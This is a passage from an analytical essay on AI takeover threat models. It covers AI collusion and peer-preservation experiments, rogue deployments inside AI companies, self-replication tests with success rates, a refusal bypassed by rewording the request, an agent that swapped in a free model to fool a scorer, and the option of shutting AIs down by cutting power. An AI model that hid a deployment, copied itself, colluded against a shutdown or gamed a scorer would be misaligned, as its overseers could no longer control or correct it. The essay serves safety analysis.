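So the experiment offers only weak support for a bloc. The models in the table also played different models rather than copies. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 played Qwen3, and Long and Teplica lied to them about their opponents. A third experiment used real copies but again varied what the models were told, so none of the three experiments tested whether a model treats a copy differently from a different model.

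*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tested 23 models in all 276 possible pairings, including each model with itself, and found that models cooperated more when they represented information in similar ways. The four games included a public goods game that multiplied contributions by 1.3, and one in which two players each demanded part of a dollar and got what they asked for only if their demands totaled a dollar or less.

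This result suggests that copies and close relatives would act as a bloc, with some rivalry between unrelated models. But several of the games reward players for anticipating each other, and two models that think alike can do well at guessing a word together without caring about each other. The experiment is better evidence that similar models can coordinate easily than that they are loyal to each other.

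*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often became free-riders in a public goods game, while models without this training mostly cooperated. If better reasoning made AIs more selfish, more capable AIs might be less likely to cooperate with each other.

The agents on the OpenAI board reasoned at length and rarely free-rode, so reasoning alone does not determine whether agents free-ride. Two differences might explain the contrast. A player in a public goods game gives something up with every contribution, while agents on the board gave up almost nothing by sharing a discovery. OpenAI had also trained its later models to work with other agents. In Long and Teplica's games, Llama 4 and Qwen3 contributed less towards the end, as selfish players should when no future rounds remain, while the agents that volunteered on the board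 did roughly the opposite.

### Protecting other models and making private deals

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that models misbehaved to protect other models, which is some of the clearest evidence for loyalty between AIs. It would be stronger evidence for a bloc if the models had to give up something they valued, such as their own survival, to protect the others. As with sharing a discovery, a small preference for helping may be enough to make a model help when it loses little by doing so.

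Agents can also favor one AI at the expense of others. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents a joint task, such as dividing up software work or arranging transfers of hospital patients. They opened a private channel between two of the agents but gave the pair no secret goal. They measured collusion by having another model judge the pair's messages and by calculating whether the pair's choices benefited the two of them at the group's expense.

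Most of the 19 models showed some tendency to collude. However, in one example, an agent's private message said only which job it would take and suggested that its partner choose another to avoid duplication, which would be good teamwork on an open channel. Nakamura and colleagues also found what they call "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude but often did not follow through. Someone who read only their messages would have thought the agents were more united than they were, which is another reason to be careful with the written reasoning from the Hugging Face incident.

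These results have elements of both a bloc and rivalry. Two agents cooperate by favouring each other, but they disadvantage other AIs. If larger groups behave the same way, a population of AIs might split into factions and never unite.

Markets show how AIs could cooperate while remaining rivals. Most research on collusion has concerned competing sellers, and Nakamura and colleagues note that pricing algorithms can coordinate prices without human intervention. The sellers need no common goal for this, only the expectation of meeting again. Suppose *n* identical sellers keep their price high and split a profit of 1 in each period. A seller that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. Keeping the price high is worth (1/*n*)/(1 − *δ*) to each seller, where *δ* is again the chance that the game continues. This is more than 1 if

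*δ* > 1 − 1/*n*.

Two sellers can sustain the high price if the chance of another period is above 50 percent, but ten need it to be above 90 percent. In either case, buyers lose while collusion lasts, which is only until one seller expects to gain more by taking the others' customers than by colluding.

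## Whether an AI could take control while it still needs people

An AI that needs people would harm itself by killing them all, but it might still be able to rule them. Dictators rely on farmers, clerks and soldiers who could bring the government down by stopping work together. Most of them keep working because they don't know whether others would stop too, and they fear punishment if too few do. Likewise, an AI's need for people protects them only if enough of them realize they are helping it gain or keep control and can bear the consequences of refusing.

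An AI might gain control from inside the company that built it, through people it pays or threatens, through robots that governments want to build, or by copying itself onto other people's computers. In each case, it would need different things from people, and people would have different chances to refuse.

### Starting inside an AI company

Ajeya Cotra helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. In August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, she described how a similar incident might grow into a takeover. Her scenario begins with a rogue deployment of perhaps 100 to 10,000 agents on an AI company's own hardware. The company trains new models every few weeks, and the rogue agents recruit some of these or tamper with their training. The newer models are more capable, so they can hide the group better and enlarge it.

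Meanwhile, the company hands more and more of its work to AIs, until the rogue group effectively runs the company and shapes every later model. By then, governments and armed forces may rely on those models for planning and for controlling weapons, which could let the group seize power by force.

The AI never has to make a chip or build a power station. The company buys the hardware and electricity, and people along the supply chain do their usual paid jobs. These workers could refuse, but they have no reason to while they believe they are serving the company's customers. The rogue agents would also be easy to overlook. If OpenAI's hardware could run about 13 million digital workers at the end of 2025, as the earlier estimate suggests, 10,000 rogue agents would have used less than 0.1 percent of it.

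Evidence from early 2026 suggests that AIs could manage only the first steps of this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very robust. METR, as quoted by the technology news site Futurism, judged that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from a company that was actively investigating. METR expected rogue deployments to become considerably more robust within months. The companies had some influence over what METR published, because they could withdraw without public notice and decided which of their private information METR could release.

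Cotra thinks a hidden, lasting rogue deployment might already be possible. If it isn't, she thinks it quite likely will be within six months, unless companies greatly improve their security. She is forecasting what AIs will be able to do, not predicting that they will do it, let alone that they will control the world by early 2027. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* explains why a rogue deployment is so far from a catastrophe. Starting one seems fundamentally easy, whereas causing a catastrophe takes either a great deal of work or a few actions far beyond human ability.

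Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a rogue deployment starts. To take over, it must then survive, bring in newer models, gain control of the company's work, and turn governments' reliance on AI into power. If each of these four steps has a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of takeover is about 6 percent. If each has an 80 percent chance, it is about 37 percent. So two people who agree with Cotra's six-month forecast can still disagree widely about how likely takeover is.

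The group's chance of staying hidden depends heavily on whether it becomes harder to find as it grows. If the company had a constant 5 percent chance of discovering the group each month, the group would have a 54 percent chance of staying hidden for one year and a 29 percent chance for two. But if the monthly chance of discovery started at 5 percent and halved every month, the group would have about a 90 percent chance of never being found. Cotra accepts that slower AI progress would give people more chances to notice, but she doubts that it would make much difference to a group that keeps improving.

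The agents in the July incident were much less stealthy than this. Cotra says that when agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster on July 19, their activity was so conspicuous that security staff quickly noticed and shut them down. She does not find this very reassuring. The agents in the earlier break-in barely thought about people because they were trying to fool an automated scorer, but the same models can reason quite well about people when they work as chatbots. If the agents had expected human investigators, they might have planned for them instead.

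People's best opportunity to refuse is probably before the company hands over its research to its AIs. The company could keep some hardware and monitoring that its AIs can't access, or not give them work that nobody can check. Governments could refuse to depend on one company's models. Both approaches would have drawbacks, and Cotra expects countries to feel that they need AI strategists and AI-controlled drones to compete with one another.

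On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes an extreme point at which people have become a hindrance in producing chips, power and everything else AI needs. She thinks every country would by then rely entirely on an automated military, and AIs could trivially take over if they wanted to. AIs that took the route through a company could gain control much earlier, because an army can come to depend on AI while people still mine the quartz for the AI's chips.

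### Workers who are paid, deceived or threatened

An AI without good robots could use people to do physical work. Futurism reports that the researcher Trenton Bricken called this "the really scary future," in which AIs can do everything else and direct people through earphones and cameras.

In their debate, Cotra and Lee agreed that this could work in principle. But Lee did not think people would put up with an AI running their whole society in this way, and hoped they wouldn't.

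People might still do an AI's work, even though Lee is probably right that most would reject an AI that openly declared itself their ruler. Delivery drivers and warehouse staff already follow instructions from apps. A technician told to replace a cooling pump can't easily tell whether the order came from the company or from a rogue AI inside it. Some people might also help knowingly, for money, for a share of power, or because they believe the AI deserves to be free.

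The fewer people the AI needs, the larger a strike must be to stop it. Let *n* be the number of people who could do the necessary work and *k* the number the AI needs. A strike stops the work only if more than *n* − *k* people join. If 50 million people have the right skills and the AI needs 40 million of them, a strike by just over 20 percent would be enough. If automation reduced the number needed to 1 million, more than 98 percent would have to join.

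Coaching through an earpiece makes it even harder for people to stop the AI by refusing to work, because it increases *n*, the number of people who could do the job. If the AI still needed 40 million workers but could coach any of 4 billion adults, 99 percent of them would have to refuse. In practice, the AI could not reach most of those adults, and it would still need workers in particular places, such as Lee's mine in Chile. Cotra is most worried about the point when AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people. A few people acting under threat, or a small group of "willing defectors", might then be enough.

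An AI would need money and bank accounts to pay workers, and governments can freeze these. It would also need phone networks that people maintain to direct the workers. If it threatened them instead, it would need guards, and human guards can change sides. It could rely less on human guards by watching every worker all day and replacing some of the guards with armed drones. But workers under threat can do a job badly in ways that are hard to prove, and an AI that can't do physical work would often have to send another worker to inspect the result.

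The workers would also need food, homes, medicine and people to look after their children. An AI that needed 40 million workers would therefore have to keep many more people than that alive and much of the ordinary economy running. Large numbers of people might survive such a takeover for as long as the AI needed them, but with very little say in how they lived.

### A robot economy that governments want

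An AI might not have to force or deceive anyone to get robots built. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that governments and companies would willingly build a robot economy, because the first to build one would gain enormous economic and military advantages.

Kokotajlo expects people to do much of the work at first. A company with superintelligent AI would buy car factories, or form partnerships with their owners, and convert them to make robots, much as factories switched to making weapons in wartime. It would pay millions of people to work in special economic zones. Many would have no construction experience, but an AI would watch through their phones and tell them where each part goes. They would build robots for mining, construction, transport and factory work, and the machine tools to make more robots. Fewer people would be needed as the robots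 took over the work.

Kokotajlo thinks a robot economy could eventually grow extremely fast. Grass can double in a few weeks and algae in a few hours, and he sees no physical law that would prevent a robot economy from doing the same. He offers this as an upper limit and doesn't expect growth to start at that speed. The limit is very loose because grass only has to make more grass, while a robot economy has to make chips, motors, steel and the machines that make them. Its growth will tend to slow to the pace of whichever of these is hardest to make.

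The supply of precision gears would limit humanoid production more than factory capacity would. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, so if a humanoid took as much factory space and labour as a car, converting a ninth of the industry would yield 10 million humanoids a year. The gear supply that Denain and Rivière counted would be enough for only about 500,000. Kokotajlo would presumably answer that superintelligent AI could quickly design around such shortages or expand the supply. Lee would expect further delays from repairs and reliability problems. These objections seem strong against a robot economy within months, but weaker against one within a decade or two.

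In this scenario people supply nearly everything, including land, permits, factories, electricity and labour, and the AI has to hide only its intentions. A government could refuse permits, limit how many robots one AI may control, or require that people be able to disable them. But the United States and China might each build a robot army for fear that the other will, even if both would prefer that neither did.

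Refusal also becomes less effective over time. At the start, a strike or a ban would halt the project, but once robots do 90 percent of the work, it might only slow it down. By then the robots could also be guarding the factories. Kokotajlo expects the default path to end in takeover and extinction, and puts the chance of the much better future he hopes for at roughly 25 to 30 percent.

Very few decision-makers might also control all these machines. Kokotajlo argues that if one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three top AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything. This assumes that the copies of each AI think and act alike, which is far from certain, but even copies that often disagree could share the same hidden fault.

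### Copies on outside hardware

An AI might instead leave its developer's data centres. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy has to include the weights and the software that runs them.

Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but smaller models give some idea of how much hardware they need. A version of the Chinese model Qwen3.5 with 122 billion weights takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. A frontier model with 2 trillion weights stored in the same way would take up nearly 2,000 gigabytes. It would need about 25 of these chips just to fit in memory, with fast connections between them, and more to do much work. Epoch AI found that five companies own most hardware of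 this kind.

Small models can run on many more machines. A version of Qwen3.6 with 27 billion weights needs only one A100, an older data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Models of this size can also fit on the best graphics cards for home computers. So an escaped AI faces a trade-off between being more capable and being able to run on more machines. Cotra suggests that an AI unable to take its own weights out of the company might set up other models outside and instruct them to help it.

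AI models' scores on tests of self-replication have risen quickly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, says that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 such tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They did best at simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power. They did worse at installing themselves and keeping their access, and AISI thought them unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

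*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which each model was told to break into a deliberately insecure server and set up a working AI there. The Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of the larger Qwen model. The table leaves out runs in which a model refused.

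| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% |
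| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% |

Some models often refused, including GPT-5.4, which did so 46 times in 82 runs. Rewording the request often got the Qwen models to comply. In another test, Air and colleagues gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, which was running on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, each copy then made the next, and the chain reached Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no further human help.

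The test was much easier than a real escape would be. Each server had one simple weakness and no defences, and the researchers told the models which server to attack. They also told the models to replicate, so the results show ability but give little evidence about whether a model would choose to do it. Air and colleagues think the hardest part in practice would be finding servers that are insecure and also have suitable chips. They did not test this, and such servers are still a small fraction of those on the internet.

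That shortage would matter more than how fast an AI could copy itself. If the number of copies doubled every hour and there were 10,000 suitable servers, the copies would fill them in about 13 hours and could not spread further. This could easily happen before anyone reacted, since Air and colleagues cite a typical delay of 10 days before a company detects an intrusion. But once owners detected the copies, they could start cleaning their machines and fixing the weaknesses.

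An AI could get more hardware by renting it. At the prices Air and colleagues report, renting 10,000 H100s would cost roughly $220 million to $350 million a year. In 2024, METR researchers thought rogue AIs might earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year through fraud, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site. They saw no decisive barrier to such AIs running at very large scale, and thought the authorities might find it impractical to locate hidden clusters. But they disagreed about whether barely capable agents would grow beyond the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. Cloud companies and banks could refuse to serve an AI if they recognised that their customer was one.

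A population of this size could do serious harm, but it would be tiny compared with the AIs working for people. By the earlier figures, 10,000 H100s were less than a tenth of 1 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the world's total grew 2.6-fold a year and the rogue AIs gained no more chips, their share would fall almost eighteenfold in three years. To keep up, they would have to keep acquiring hardware while people guarded it more carefully. This is one reason Cotra worries much more about AIs inside the leading companies, which already have the newest models and the most chips.

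### The power to switch off

People can still switch off most of the AIs in the world. Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts of power by late 2027. That would mean only 20 to 30 sites if each used as much power as Seattle, about one gigawatt, but there will be more because many sites are smaller. Satellites can see their cooling equipment, which has to stand outdoors. Few countries could host a replacement on this scale, since 30 gigawatts is about 5 percent of American electricity generation but 50 percent of France's and 90 percent of the UK's.

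Cutting power to a site might require shutting off its gas and stopping its backup generators as well as disconnecting it from the grid. Staff could do all of this, or just turn off the machines, as long as they controlled the site and agreed that they should.

OpenAI's site in Abilene will cost about $32 billion. If that cost has to be recovered over five years, each day the hardware sits idle wastes about $18 million. A government could accept that loss in an emergency, even across 25 such sites. Losing everything that relied on AI would probably cost far more.

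Cotra uses "parity" for the point at which an industry would slow down more if it lost its AIs than if it lost its people. Suppose hospitals, banks and power companies all pass that point before robots can maintain a data centre. The AIs would still need technicians every week, but a long shutdown of the AIs might hurt people more than a general strike would. Each side could then do terrible damage to the other, and people would be in a much weaker position than if they could shut the AIs down safely.

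People may also disagree about whether the danger is real. Suppose a shutdown would cost $500 billion and would prevent $50 trillion of harm if a rogue AI exists. The shutdown is worth ordering if the chance that a rogue AI exists is above 1 percent. Two officials who accept these figures will still disagree about the shutdown if one puts the chance at 3 percent and the other puts it at 0.3 percent. The evidence could stay unclear for a long time. Companies increasingly use AIs to investigate other AIs, and Cotra points out that investigators might dismiss signs of sabotage as the careless mistakes that AIs often make.

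A company that shut down its AI alone would lose customers to its rivals, and a country that did so might fear falling behind in weapons. Kokotajlo wants governments to develop ways to verify an agreement without having to trust one another. He thinks it would be fairly easy to track where most chips are and whether they are on, but harder to tell what they are doing. Tracking their location and whether they are on might be enough to verify a complete shutdown.

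Copies scattered across outside hardware would be the hardest to remove. Air and colleagues warn that once an AI starts spreading, "there is no single off switch". After the July attack, Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its main clusters, according to Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra. Patel compares a future attempt to pause AI development with trying to rid Florida of mosquitoes, because hidden AIs would keep interfering. The comparison fits small models on thousands of insecure servers better than it fits frontier models, which need machines that somebody is paying to power and cool. People could start by securing the largest sites.

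Patel also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to own most of the world's computing power from 2028. People would then have fewer places to switch off, but an AI that secretly controlled one of those companies would have far more hardware from the start.

### Whether scarce chips would unite AIs

Nearly all AIs depend on the same power grids and chip factories, so they share a weakness. They also have a reason to compete for chips, because a chip that runs one AI at full capacity cannot run another.

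How people behave could decide which of these matters more. Suppose AIs A and B each run on 100 chips, and people plan to switch off half of each AI's chips. If the AIs could stop the plan by each devoting 20 chips to the effort, each would be 30 chips better off by working together. But if people instead offer A half of B's chips in return for evidence against B, A gains 50 chips by informing on B. Misaligned AIs that would help people remove a rival might therefore join forces against a plan to cut power to all of them. For the same reason, a general shutdown is best done quickly, before the AIs have time to organise.

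A hardware shortage would cause conflict among copies of one model mainly if each copy wants to keep running. The July agents took turns on a hacked computer and mostly obeyed whichever agent was managing it, but an agent sacrifices much less by waiting a few minutes for a turn than by giving up the chip it runs on.

Shortages can also lead an AI to break rules without helping or fighting other AIs. Robert Wiblin argues that limited computing power was the main reason a model might start a rogue deployment in mid-2026. Developers usually give an agent a fixed budget and train it hard to finish its task, so extra computing power makes success more likely. He describes an agent whose instructions were to use GPT-3.5. It noticed that the scorer checked only the results, so it searched online for a free model and used that instead. Larger budgets might reduce this incentive, though an agent with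 an impossible task could use up any budget.

Outside the companies, escaped AIs would compete for the same few insecure servers. Criminals who secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers already compete this way, and their programs often delete rival miners. Escaped AIs might delete each other too, even though they would share an interest in keeping those servers insecure. Inside the companies, people decide who gets the chips, so they can reward an AI that reports a plot. They would lose much of that power if they let AIs allocate the chips.
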